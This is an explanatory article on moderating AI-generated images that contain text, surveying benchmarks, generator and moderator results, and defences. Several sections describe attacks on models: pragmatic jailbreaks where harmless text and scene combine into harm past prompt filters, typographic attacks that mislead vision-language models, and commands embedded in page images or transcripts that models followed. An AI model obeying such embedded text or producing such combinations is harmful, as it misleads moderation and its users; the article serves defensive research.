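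Facebook AI's Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020, a test with more than 10,000 newly made memes, works on the same principle as the mushroom table. For memes that annotators had marked as hateful, the developers collected "benign confounders", which *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) defines as the smallest replacement of the picture or the text that makes a meme harmless. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of "love the way you smell today", which is hateful with a picture of a skunk but would be a compliment with a bunch of roses. A hateful meme, a version with a new picture and a version with new text fill three of the four cells in the mushroom table.

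The search for replacements also revealed memes in which the text or the picture was hateful by itself. If no new text could make a meme harmless, the picture alone was hateful. Nearly all the hate found in a single part was in the text, so moderators still need a good text check alongside any check of the two together.

*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes a dataset in which 40% of memes are hateful only when text and picture are combined, 10% are hateful in one part alone, 40% are harmless counterparts (half with a new picture and half with new text), and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. This mix makes it harder, but not impossible, to classify memes from one part alone. A hypothetical text-only system that gave the best verdict for every text would fail only where a hateful meme and a harmless one share the same words, so it could still be right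 about 80% of the time. Early systems fell well short of that even with access to both parts. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) cites 64.73% accuracy for the best methods at the time, well below human performance.

Some newer safety benchmarks have much easier shortcuts. MOSSBench pairs the same photographs with harmless and harmful requests. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell the harmful items from the harmless ones even when a blank grey image replaced each photograph. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, was between 0.96 and 0.98. A high score on pictures with text is therefore weak evidence that a system combines the two. The paper's remedy includes a symmetric four-way control,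 which resembles the exit-sign test.

### How often generators produce joint harm

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested nine image generators on requests for a scene with a written message, where only the combination was harmful. GPT-4 drafted the requests. The researchers removed any whose scene or message was unsafe by itself, then kept the strongest 10% in each subclass. The final 1,400 requests cover hate speech (500), physical harm (400), fraud (300) and pornography (200). Because of this selection, the test is a stress test and doesn't show how often joint harm occurs in ordinary use.

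GPT-4o judged the pictures. The table also gives the accuracy of the rendered text, as measured by OCR with partial matches allowed.

| Generator | Judged jointly unsafe | Text accuracy (partial matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 59.1% | 37.0% |
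| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |

The generators rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This makes sense because text must be readable to combine with a picture to cause harm. Safe Latent Diffusion has built-in safety mechanisms, but its low rate may therefore be due mostly to poor spelling, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

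The DALL·E rates cover only pictures that OpenAI's own filter let through. The filter let through 76.9% of requests to DALL·E 3, so about 52% of all requests led to an unsafe picture. The judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels on 74.3% of 482 pictures and wrongly flagged about 24% of the safe ones. That false-alarm rate can't apply to every generator, because the judge flagged only 7.4% of Safe Latent Diffusion's pictures, so no single correction would fix the whole table.

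Existing prompt filters barely helped. The researchers tested them by adding 5,600 harmless variants to the 1,400 harmful requests, so a filter that passed everything would be right 80% of the time. Word lists scored between 79.1% and 79.8% across the four categories. OpenAI's moderation tool had the best result, 80.3% on hate speech, but fell to 76.8% on pornography. Language models prompted to reason in steps scored at most 73.9%. A filter trained on joint harm scored 80.0%, which is no better than passing everything if its test set had the same share of harmless requests.

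In some categories, image filters did slightly better than passing every picture. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, judged 65.0% of the hate-speech pictures correctly, compared with 59.9% for passing them all. On fraud, it scored 61.0%, compared with 59.7%.

Three online services also let most requests through. Given 44 of the hate-speech requests, Midjourney rejected none, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. Between 24.4% and 39.7% of the resulting pictures were unsafe.

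Most of these generators are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues later added Stable Diffusion 3 (57.0% unsafe) and FLUX (47.4%), but GPT-4o had changed by then, so these figures are not comparable with the table. The closest evidence for current products is *AnimalFarm* (2026), which tests requests for hateful pictures of human-like characters but does not test combinations of text and picture separately. OpenAI's safeguards stopped some requests to GPT Image 2, which produced a picture for 66.6% to 81.8% of requests across three tasks, the lowest rates of any model tested. However, 91.1% to 100% of the pictures it produced were hateful.

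### Do current models combine the parts?

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, turned the requests from Liu and colleagues' study into a test for moderators. They generated the scenes with FLUX and added the text afterwards, because the generator often misspelled it. They then put a positive phrase on the same scene to make a harmless counterpart. The final set, MuPHI, has 659 harmful and 971 harmless pictures, all with clean lettering, so reading errors should have little effect on the results.

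The researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless pictures, and put chance at 50. Without special prompting, six open VLMs scored between 45.9 and 67.3, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. The largest open model, with 32 billion parameters, scored lowest. The open models tended to flag too much, and only GPT-5.5 reliably recognised harmless pictures. On the older Hateful Memes data, GPT-5.5 scored only 71.7, perhaps because those memes often depend on outside knowledge.

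On 96 test pictures, the open models described the scene and the text adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but explained why the combination was harmful in only 52.1% to 76.0% of cases. One picture showed a machine producing banknotes above the words "look like a million bucks". One model described a device handling currency and identified the words as a common idiom, but missed the suggestion of counterfeiting.

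Matched pairs give a stricter test, because a model gets credit only for judging both versions correctly. The best result was 35% on 457 MuPHI pairs that differ in text, and 25% on 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs that differ in picture. Random guessing would also be expected to score 25%. The overall scores were much higher, so they overstate how well the models combine text and picture.

A text-only system might also do fairly well on MuPHI by judging how cheerful the words sound, because each harmless counterpart keeps the scene and changes only the text, and the new text is always positive. Adding counterparts with the same text and a different scene would make that strategy fail.

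Training on labelled examples raises a model's scores but doesn't clearly teach it to interpret text and picture together. ProCap, a meme detector, scored 80.8 on the dataset it was trained on but 47.3 and 49.8 on two others. Saha and colleagues rewarded a model for its verdict and also for identifying the evidence in the text and the picture and explaining how the two connect. This raised scores on 81% of the tests on unfamiliar datasets, but by an average of only 2.5 points.

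### Guidance from the design of memes

Memes also change quickly, so a detector trained on last year's memes may miss this year's. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that persist as memes change. Its method, RepMD, collects harmful memes that at least three of five VLMs miss. A larger model explains each failure and reconstructs the steps the designer probably took, such as attaching a general complaint to one group of people. RepMD stores these steps in a graph, removes redundant ones, and retrieves the relevant ones to guide a VLM when it examines a new meme.

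With the guidance, Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 81.1%, the paper's headline figure, and GPT-4o's rose from 69.4% to 82.3%. When the guidance came from other types of meme, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 19.5 for three earlier detectors. Jiang and colleagues also built guidance from one quarter's Twitter memes and tested it on the next quarter's. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50% to 65% for the second quarter of 2025 and from 65% to 78% for the fourth, on only 100 memes each time. These datasets include memes whose text is offensive by itself, so the gains are not specific to harm that arises from text and picture together.

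In a small trial, the researchers used the same guidance to try to keep an image generator from producing harmful memes. A language model used the graph to rewrite each request or add an instruction not to draw the harmful element. The table shows how many requests led Qwen-Image to produce a harmful meme.

| Type of meme | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
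| Misogyny | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Offensiveness | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sarcasm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Toxicity | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In total, harmful results fell from 33 of 52 to 3 of 52. The individual rows are much weaker evidence, because one harmful result in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 38%. The researchers also built the requests from the same kind of guidance that the protective model later consulted, which probably made the requests easier to recognise.

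They report no results for harmless requests, and a system that refused every request would have scored zero in every row. The sarcasm result is a particular reason to check whether systems refuse harmless requests too, because plenty of sarcasm is harmless. A larger trial would need matched harmless requests, such as one for a joke about how tiring parenting is that doesn't blame women for it.

### Moderators that see the whole picture

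A joint moderator is a VLM that judges the finished picture, including its text, against a policy. LlavaGuard, an early example, is an existing VLM trained further on image moderation. In a typical VLM, an image encoder turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers, which enter the language model together with the words of the instruction. Attention layers then let information from each patch affect how the model processes the others. The patches showing "Exit left" can therefore change how the model processes the patches showing the door, an interaction that a sum of separate scores cannot capture.

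Later moderators use variations of this design. ImageGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are also VLMs trained further on image moderation. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a cut-down version of its Llama 4 Scout model. Shieldstral, the smallest at 3 billion parameters, frames moderation under a given policy as a yes-or-no question.

This design makes it possible to learn joint harm, but the training data may offer few examples. *CSR-Bench* (2026) describes a search for such examples in SPA-VL, an existing safety dataset. Of roughly 80,000 samples, only 40 pairs were left after the researchers required the text and the picture to be harmless individually. A moderator trained on data like this could do well by learning to spot harmful pictures and harmful words separately. This may partly explain why the dedicated moderators in FVH-Bench missed most of the harmful pictures, although the harm in that benchmark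 is not always joint.

A joint moderator's main advantage over an OCR pipeline is context. It can distinguish the hospital sign from the innuendo and notice when an insult on a sign has been crossed out. It may also cope better when transcription fails, since a pipeline would then have to judge the picture from a bad transcript. Among the DALL·E 3 pictures where OCR matched none of the requested text, GPT-4o still judged 43.2% of those for hate speech and 81.0% of those for physical harm to be unsafe.

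An operator that replaces OCR with a vision-language model (VLM) loses a separate record of the words. Staff can search an OCR transcript, compare it with a list of banned phrases, or show it to a user who appeals. A VLM can also produce a transcript, but it may be inaccurate, and the model's verdict may not be based on the words it reports. A VLM also costs more to run than a small text classifier, and text in the picture can mislead it.

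An operator can give the VLM both the picture and the OCR transcript. Saha and colleagues tested a related step, asking models to describe the scene and the text separately before considering the combination. The open models' scores on MuPHI rose by an average of 17.5 points, but GPT-5.5's fell from 81.1 to 77.7, so operators should test the step on their own model. The VLM should also still have the picture as input when it produces its verdict, because a written description might mention a corridor with a fire exit but leave out which side the exit is on.

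A text check that takes little compute can also screen the transcript first and block wording that would be harmful beside any picture. Everything else still needs the joint check, because the dangerous combinations can't be identified from the text or the picture alone. The joint check would therefore run on a very large number of harmless pictures, and the open models, which tend to flag too much, would wrongly flag many of them.

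## Text that misleads the model reading it

A VLM has to read the text in a picture to judge it, but that text can also influence the model's judgment. For example, a generated poster for a village fair might include the line "Approved by the council". A moderator should treat that line as part of the poster's content, not as evidence that the poster is acceptable, because a generator can draw those words on any image.

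Misleading labels and embedded instructions cause different errors. A misleading label, such as the "teapot" note on the toaster, changes what a model recognises. This can happen even to a simple classifier that cannot follow instructions. An embedded instruction is text that a VLM may follow as a command. For example, a worksheet headed "Answer in French" might lead a VLM to write its moderation report in French. Both errors can happen by accident, because packaging and worksheets contain such text for ordinary reasons.

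People can also add text to mislead a model deliberately. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that overlaid text can shift a VLM's judgement of whether an image is AI-generated, partly because of what the text means. *Not Just Text* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that text in an input image can similarly influence the output of image generators that accept pictures as input.

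### Meaning and appearance

Misleading text could affect a model through its meaning or simply by being conspicuous. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested this on 600 question-image pairs with misleading text in the image, 200 from each of three test sets. The researchers altered the text in one of ten ways, then had two open VLMs answer each question. Five changes affected only the text's appearance: blurring, lower contrast, a new font, a slight rotation and a smaller size. The other five changed or removed its meaning, for instance by substituting a vaguer word, replacing the letters with gibberish or deleting the text.

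| Version of the image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Misleading text left as it was | 57.08% |
| Appearance changed | 64.64% |
| Meaning changed or removed | 86.57% |
| Clean image, without the misleading text | 88.92% |

The misleading text reduced accuracy by about 32 points. Changing its appearance recovered roughly a quarter of that loss, while changing its meaning recovered more than nine-tenths. The appearance changes were mild enough to leave the words readable. A blur strong enough to destroy the meaning could also help, but it would stop a moderator from reading the text.

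In a second experiment, on 1,810 pairs, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with words that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question. For a question about the colour of a cloth, "green" would be relevant, unlike an abstract word. When the words were unrelated to both the question and the picture, accuracy was close to the level on clean images. Relevant words still affected the answers, and accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower when the picture did not support them than when it did.

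This result is awkward for moderation because a moderator has to check whether anything in the picture, including the writing, breaks a rule. Almost all the text is therefore relevant, whereas someone asking about the colour of a cloth can safely ignore most of it.

### Replacing the text before asking

QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues built on these findings, works without access to a model's internals:

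1. The VLM reads the text in the image, and an OCR engine supplies its position.
2. The VLM selects the text that might influence its answer.
3. The system makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with different irrelevant words in each.
4. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers are valid and agree, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original image.

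Across four VLMs, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that misleading text had caused. It introduced errors in only 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been correct despite the text. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 85.8%, and the weaker Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 46.8% to 78.0%.

The agreement rule helps the model still answer some questions that require reading. If someone asks what a shop sign says, the two copies contain different words and produce different answers, so the system returns to the original. With this rule, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score on text-reading questions, compared with about 40% with only one edited copy and no agreement check.

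The same rule could fail badly on a yes-or-no moderation question. Suppose the question is whether the whiteboard with the false notice "Budget meeting cancelled" makes a false claim. QuISE might replace the notice with "velvet" in one copy of the image and "gravel" in the other. The VLM would answer "no" for both, and QuISE would adopt that answer because the two agree, even if the VLM had caught the false claim in the original. Lu and colleagues designed QuISE to answer questions about pictures, and an operator could not safely reuse it unchanged to moderate rendered text.

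### Suppressing the parts of CLIP that respond to text

Developers can instead change the model. CLIP, the model behind the Stable Diffusion filter, also supplies the image encoder for many VLMs. Each layer of the encoder has several attention heads, which carry information from patches of the picture to a summary position that represents the whole picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a way to find the heads that carry information about text and switch them off.

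In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for these heads without using labelled images. They train a small network that breaks each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They then score the features in two ways.

The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another:

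clarity = average of cos(v(i), v(j)) over all pairs of those pictures

Here v(i) is CLIP's numerical representation of picture i, and the cosine is highest for pictures with similar representations. A feature that responds to Siamese cats has a high score because its pictures all show similar cats, but one that responds to lettering has a low score because its pictures may include a book cover, a bottle and a watermarked landscape.

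For the text attribution score, the researchers add text to a known part of each picture and calculate how strongly each patch supports the feature:

text attribution = T ÷ (T + O)

T is the average support per patch among patches with added text, and O is the average among the other patches. A score near 1 means that the feature depends mostly on the text. The researchers average the scores of each head's features and select the heads that stand out from the rest of their layer. In those heads, they stop the patches from passing information to the summary position.

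They also tested a gated version, which suppresses a selected head only when its output is unusually strong. The gate suppresses the head if (f − μ) ÷ σ exceeds a chosen threshold, where f is the strength of the head's contribution and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that strength for clean images.

The table gives the average accuracy of five CLIP models at naming the object in a picture. RTA-100 has 1,000 real and synthetic pictures with misleading text. For the last column, an image generator added text to photographs, in forms such as neon signs and watermarks.

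| Defence | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Text added by a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity, with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| Text attribution, with gate | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for one CLIP model on a small set of pictures with sticky notes. The worst loss on clean pictures was 3.3 points, for the largest model with heads chosen by clarity, and the gate reduced it to 0.4 points. The choice of heads matters, because suppressing the same number at random lowered average accuracy on pictures with added text for three of the five models.

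The benefit was much smaller in complete VLMs. Suppressing selected heads in their image encoders raised accuracy by about one point in the Gemma and Qwen families and did not significantly help InternVL. Suppressing the selected heads worked clearly better than suppressing one random set only on the hardest questions. An earlier paper from the same team, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), claimed "substantial gains" for VLMs, but the later, more detailed results are a reason for caution about that claim.

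These defences also cannot separate misleading words from words that a moderator needs. Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of text-sensitive heads as real words did, which suggests that the method finds heads that respond to the form of writing, not its meaning. Liu, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing these heads sacrifices some legitimate reading, but leave measuring that loss to future work. The Stable Diffusion filter would probably lose its limited ability to recognise offensive words. *Dyslexify* recommends its altered models for applications where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text, which excludes checks on rendered text.

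### A moderator cannot simply ignore text

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict directly in *Read or Ignore?*. Their benchmark has questions about the objects in a photograph and questions about its text, with and without misleading text added to the photograph. They compared an unmodified VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a version trained to answer object questions despite misleading text. They also trained a version on both kinds of question.

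| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object questions, misleading text added | Text questions, nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.7 | 49.5 |
| Trained on object questions only | 98.1 | 30.3 |
| Trained on both | 97.9 | 53.3 |

Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated errors about objects but cut the model's reading score by more than a third. The 13-billion-parameter version lost even more, with its reading score falling from 54.5 to 15.3. Training on both object and reading questions avoided the loss, so a model can learn to use text only when the question calls for it.

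*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes another way to control when a model reads the text in an image. Its image encoder takes a written instruction to represent either the text or the rest of the picture. An operator could therefore run the same encoder twice, once for each.

Both approaches rely on someone specifying whether the text matters, but moderation questions usually require the text and the picture together. The moderator of the village poster needs to know that it says "Approved by the council" without assuming that the council approved it. Learning when to read text does not by itself teach a model to make that distinction.

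### Separating transcription from judgement

One possible solution is to divide the work among three components. A reader transcribes the text and records its position. A text judge checks the transcript, marked as a quotation from an untrusted picture, against the policy. A picture judge receives the image with all detected text covered, so the line about the council's approval cannot influence the judgement of what the poster depicts.

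Covering the text suits a picture judge well. When Lu and colleagues deleted the selected text instead of replacing it, their defence was 0.9 to 2.5 points more accurate on images with misleading text. The share of text-reading performance that the models kept also fell by 37 to 42 points, but a picture judge doesn't need to read text.

This approach still depends on finding the text. If the reader misses a line, the text judge never receives it and the picture judge receives an image with that line uncovered. Covering a large caption can also hide part of the scene.

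The text judge has a different weakness. It can obey commands in a transcript even when the transcript is labelled as a quotation. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about documents that contained embedded commands, and told the models that the documents were untrusted. In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B followed 1.11% of the commands when given images of the pages, but 41.80% when given OCR transcripts of the same pages. Transcribing the text could therefore make a moderator easier to mislead.

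Giving a model page images instead of text is not reliably safer, however. Qwen followed another type of command in 78% of its answers about page images. Rates vary widely between models, and Haiku 5.5 followed no more than about 5% of any type of command in the main comparison, whether it received text or images. Models can also read a command without following it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accurately copied more than 90% of the commands from page images but followed between 0% and 58% of them, depending on the type. The study used question-answering tasks, so the rates may differ when a model's only job is to return a moderation verdict.

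An operator can reduce the risk by using components that do not follow instructions. A traditional OCR engine only outputs characters, whereas a VLM might follow an instruction in the image instead of transcribing it. A toxicity classifier such as Detoxify only produces scores, so it cannot carry out a command, although other words in the transcript can still change its score. Recognizing a fraudulent letter or a false headline takes a more capable model, and the operator should test that model with harmless embedded instructions before relying on it.

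More fundamentally, the split cannot detect harm that arises only from the combination of text and picture. If an exit sign doesn't match its corridor, for example, the text judge receives an ordinary direction and the picture judge receives an ordinary corridor, so both pass their part. The text judge may also miss context that makes text harmless, such as the line through a crossed-out insult.

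Adding a VLM that sees the whole picture would let the system assess text and scene together again, but would also expose a judge to misleading text again. The operator could limit the damage by letting this joint judge add objections but not overrule the text judge or the picture judge. Misleading text might then cause it to miss a harm that arises only from text and picture together, but could not make it cancel the other judges' objections. However, the joint judge also could not clear the crossed-out insult. Letting it clear mild language, but not dangerous instructions, would reduce these false positives at a limited risk.

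None of these studies tests the three-part split as a moderation system. Researchers could test it fairly by taking generated pictures on which human reviewers agree and making two copies of each, one with an irrelevant line such as "Printed on recycled paper" and one with a line that bears on the verdict, such as "Approved by the council". If the second line changes more verdicts than the first, the moderator is being swayed by the line's meaning rather than the space it covers. Running a single VLM and the split on the same pictures would show how much protection the split provides, and a separate set of joint harms would show what it misses. If the single VLM rarely changes its verdict, an operator has little reason to accept those misses.

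## Checks before, inside and after generation

Most of the checks described so far examine a finished picture. An operator can also act on the request before generation starts, or intervene in the generator while it runs. The choice determines what evidence is available, how long users wait, and whether the protection still works once anyone can download the model's weights (the learned numbers that control what it draws).

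| Place | Evidence available | Delay | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: prompt filter or rewriting | The exact request, but not words the generator will compose | One text check | Users can skip it |
| Inside: changed weights | None, because the change alters what the model draws | None after training | Stays in the file, but more training can undo it |
| Inside: added detector | The encoded request or a half-finished picture | Small, and stopping early saves time | Users can leave it out |
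| After: image filter | The finished words and scene | The whole generation plus the check | Users can skip it |

### Checking and rewriting the request

A prompt filter uses little compute because it runs before the model generates an image. Detoxify recognises every offensive word in ToxicBench when it is given as plain text, so a hosted service could stop most requests for those words with a very simple filter. The benchmark is therefore most relevant to models that people run without a prompt filter.

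Requests that hide their purpose are harder to catch. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a large language model that judges a request's intent before generation. The model caught 64 of 100 disguised requests for harmful text and wrongly blocked 4 of 200 harmless inputs. Half of the harmless inputs were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the rest were exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Photo captions rarely ask for writing, and few people send exam questions to an image generator, so the 2% false positive rate is a poor guide to how often the check would block a harmless sign or poster. A more useful test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a training slide about scam letters.

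A large language model is also slower than a small classifier. *InGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, notes that live services tend to use compact text classifiers for speed, but that the classifiers' small size limits their accuracy. An operator could run the small classifier on every request and send only the uncertain ones to the larger model.

A language model can rewrite the harmful part of a request before the image is generated, as in the small meme trial by Jiang and colleagues. The user then gets a picture where a filter would have blocked the request. Rewriting is riskier for rendered text than for scenes because users often need exact words. For example, someone who requests a protest sign quoting the minister's "turnips" remark has no use for a sign that changes the quotation. The operator should at least tell the user that the wording has changed.

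An operator can also have a language model write any text that the user's prompt leaves unspecified. If someone requests an infographic on the water cycle, the language model can write every label and sentence, a guard model can check them, and the image generator can then receive the exact text to draw. This allows the guard model to check the words before the image is generated, although the finished image still needs a check.

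### Changing what the generator writes

Kumar and colleagues wanted protection that would stay with a model after someone downloads it. In their February 2025 preprint, they tested three existing methods that change the model itself, all designed to address abusive language or explicit scenes.

AURA comes from research on language models. It measures how well the output of each neuron, a unit that produces a single number, separates offensive prompts from harmless ones. The score is the neuron's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AURA weakens every neuron that scores above 0.5, the highest scorers most. A diffusion model runs each neuron at every denoising step, so Kumar and colleagues used the neuron's peak output across all the steps.

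ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) retrains part of the generator. A diffusion model can predict the noise in a picture with or without a prompt. ESD trains it to make the same prediction for an unsafe concept as it would with no prompt, so the concept stops guiding the picture. ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, so the researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could barely render text even before retraining.

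Safe-CLIP retrains the CLIP encoder to move the encodings of unsafe inputs towards those of similar safe ones, while changing the encodings of safe inputs as little as possible.

Kumar and colleagues' own method, NSFW-Intervention ("not safe for work"), also retrained CLIP in this first version. GPT-4 supplied a harmless substitute for each offensive word, chosen to be close in meaning and spelling. Suppose that "turnip" is the insult and "tulip" is its substitute. The training loss, in its usual form, is:

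loss = 1 − cos( E(x), E₀(y) )

Here x is the prompt for a sign reading "turnip", y is the same prompt with "tulip", E is the encoder in training, and E₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. Training therefore makes the encoder represent a "turnip" sign the way the original represented a "tulip" sign, and the rest of the generator should then draw "tulip". The researchers also tried just pushing offensive prompts away from their old encodings, but the loss was around one billionth, too small to train on.

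To compare the methods, the researchers generated pictures from the same prompts and random seeds before and after each change, then transcribed the text. The table shows two measures. Character F1 combines the share of requested characters that appear in the transcript with the share of transcribed characters that were requested, so extra writing lowers it. The n-gram distance ignores extra writing. A good method would greatly lower F1 and raise the distance for offensive words, while leaving both unchanged for harmless ones.

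| Method | F1, harmless | F1, offensive | N-gram distance, harmless | N-gram distance, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 | 1.70 → 3.90 | 1.00 → 3.56 |
| ESD (on the older model) | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 | 3.24 → 5.34 | 3.60 → 6.90 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| NSFW-Intervention | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 | 1.70 → 2.45 | 1.00 → 3.05 |

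The preprint's main table gives AURA's final distance for offensive text as 1.56, but its appendix and the later conference paper both give 3.56, which also fits the stated change. For Safe-CLIP, the preprint gives final distances of 1.05 for harmless text and 1.77 for offensive text, with changes of 2.75 and 2.77. Each stated change equals the starting value plus the final value, so two columns may be swapped. If so, the true changes are 1.05 and 1.77, and Safe-CLIP is much more selective than the stated changes suggest. The conference paper has different numbers with the same problem.

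Kumar and colleagues claim that NSFW-Intervention damages offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text. The n-gram distance supports this, rising by 2.05 for offensive text and 0.75 for harmless text. But character F1 falls more on harmless text (30 points) than on offensive text (23.5 points). AURA and Safe-CLIP both reduce F1 more on offensive text, as intended. NSFW-Intervention increases plain edit distance almost equally, by 4.65 for harmless text and 4.56 for offensive text.

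Extra text probably explains much of the disagreement between the measures. If the altered model draws "tulip" correctly but adds a line of gibberish below it, the n-gram distance stays at zero while the other two measures get worse. The n-gram distance is better for judging whether an insult is still recognisable. But a florist who wanted a sign reading "tulip" can't use one with gibberish on it, so the claim that harmless text survives is overstated.

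In the preprint's search for good training settings, harmless text ended up with a lower F1 than offensive text in 8 of 13 settings, which is another reason for doubt. The loss may be part of the cause, since it has no term to keep the encodings of harmless prompts from changing.

AURA's results also varied widely between generators. On FLUX, the best at rendering text, F1 for offensive words fell only from 97.4 to 95.8. A method that works by disrupting text may have little effect on a model that spells very reliably.

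### The revised method

The version that Kumar and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026 drops the text-encoder approach. According to a footnote, that approach "consistently underperformed" the new method and does not suit every architecture. The revised NSFW-Intervention trains only the attention layers that earlier research had linked to drawing text. These are a few of up to 40 layers, according to *Memes Without Hate Speech* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the researchers' institute.

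The new training data consists of pairs of pictures. The researchers generate a picture of the "turnip" sign and save the model's intermediate results. They then reuse those results while generating the "tulip" version, which gives two nearly identical pictures with different words. Training adds noise to the first picture and teaches the model to recover the second:

loss = ‖ w(t) × ( f(A(t), t, e) − B ) ‖²

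A(t) is the "turnip" picture with the amount of noise for step t, and e is the encoding of the "turnip" prompt. The function f gives the model's prediction of the clean picture, and B is the "tulip" picture. The weight w(t) is larger for the steps at which lettering becomes clear. In Stable Diffusion 3, training only the chosen text layers raised the distance for offensive text by 3.63, while training all the comparable attention layers raised it by only 0.49.

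| Generator | N-gram distance, harmless | N-gram distance, offensive | CLIP-Score, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.27 → 4.34 | 1.84 → 5.47 | 91.4 → 85.1 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.67 → 5.45 | 1.85 → 6.57 | 89.6 → 81.4 |
| SDXL | 2.35 → 7.10 | 2.11 → 7.80 | 82.2 → 71.4 |

The CLIP-Score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Character F1 no longer appears in the main comparison, but even the authors' preferred measure shows substantial damage to harmless text. On Stable Diffusion 3, the new method raises the distance for harmless text by 2.07, nearly as much as AURA (2.20) and far more than the preprint's method (0.75). It also disrupts offensive text much more than either of them. On SDXL, harmless words are more than seven edits away from what the user requested.

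The clearest evidence comes from a user study in which participants judged whether pictures were safe or unsafe and whether harmless text was readable. They recognised offensive text in 78.7% of cases before the change and 26.6% afterwards. For misspelled offensive words, which were not in the training data, recognition fell from 76.4% to 11.5%. The share of harmless text they could read also fell, from 83.4% to 55.4%. The method is clearly selective, but it made about a third of the readable harmless text unreadable and failed to hide about a third of the offensive text that participants could recognise before.

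That would be a bad tradeoff for a service with mostly harmless users. If 100 of every 10,000 requests for text were offensive and the study's rates applied, the change would make about 52 offensive pictures unrecognisable and about 2,775 harmless ones unreadable. The second figure may be too high, because ToxicBench's harmless words are deliberately similar to the offensive ones, and the change might affect an ordinary café menu less. The modified model would be worth testing on menus and timetables before anyone uses it.

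### Methods tested only on other harms

Several newer methods work inside the generator, but their tests do not cover rendered text.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain the text encoder with a loss that has two parts:

loss = average change for safe prompts − λ × average change for unsafe prompts

Each change is the distance between a prompt's old and new encodings, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. This loss explicitly protects harmless prompts, which NSFW-Intervention's does not. On four sets of manually written unsafe prompts, SafeText removed about 99% of exposed body parts, compared with 80% to 87% for ESD. Hu and colleagues define harm as sexual content or nudity and measure it with a detector that counts exposed body parts, so a picture of an insulting sign would score zero. SafeText also moves unsafe prompts away from their old encodings without specifying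 where they should go, so any writing in the new image could still be harmful.

*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) improves on Safe-CLIP, which treated every generated caption and picture in its training data as unsafe. In ShieldCLIP's new dataset of 195,000 examples, 47.7% of the generated pairs contained a safe caption, a safe picture or both. ShieldCLIP labels captions and pictures separately and redirects only the unsafe ones. The dataset has a category for slurs, so the encoder might learn to redirect some requests for offensive signs. The listed tests cover image search, two versions of Stable Diffusion and a VLM, but not rendered text.

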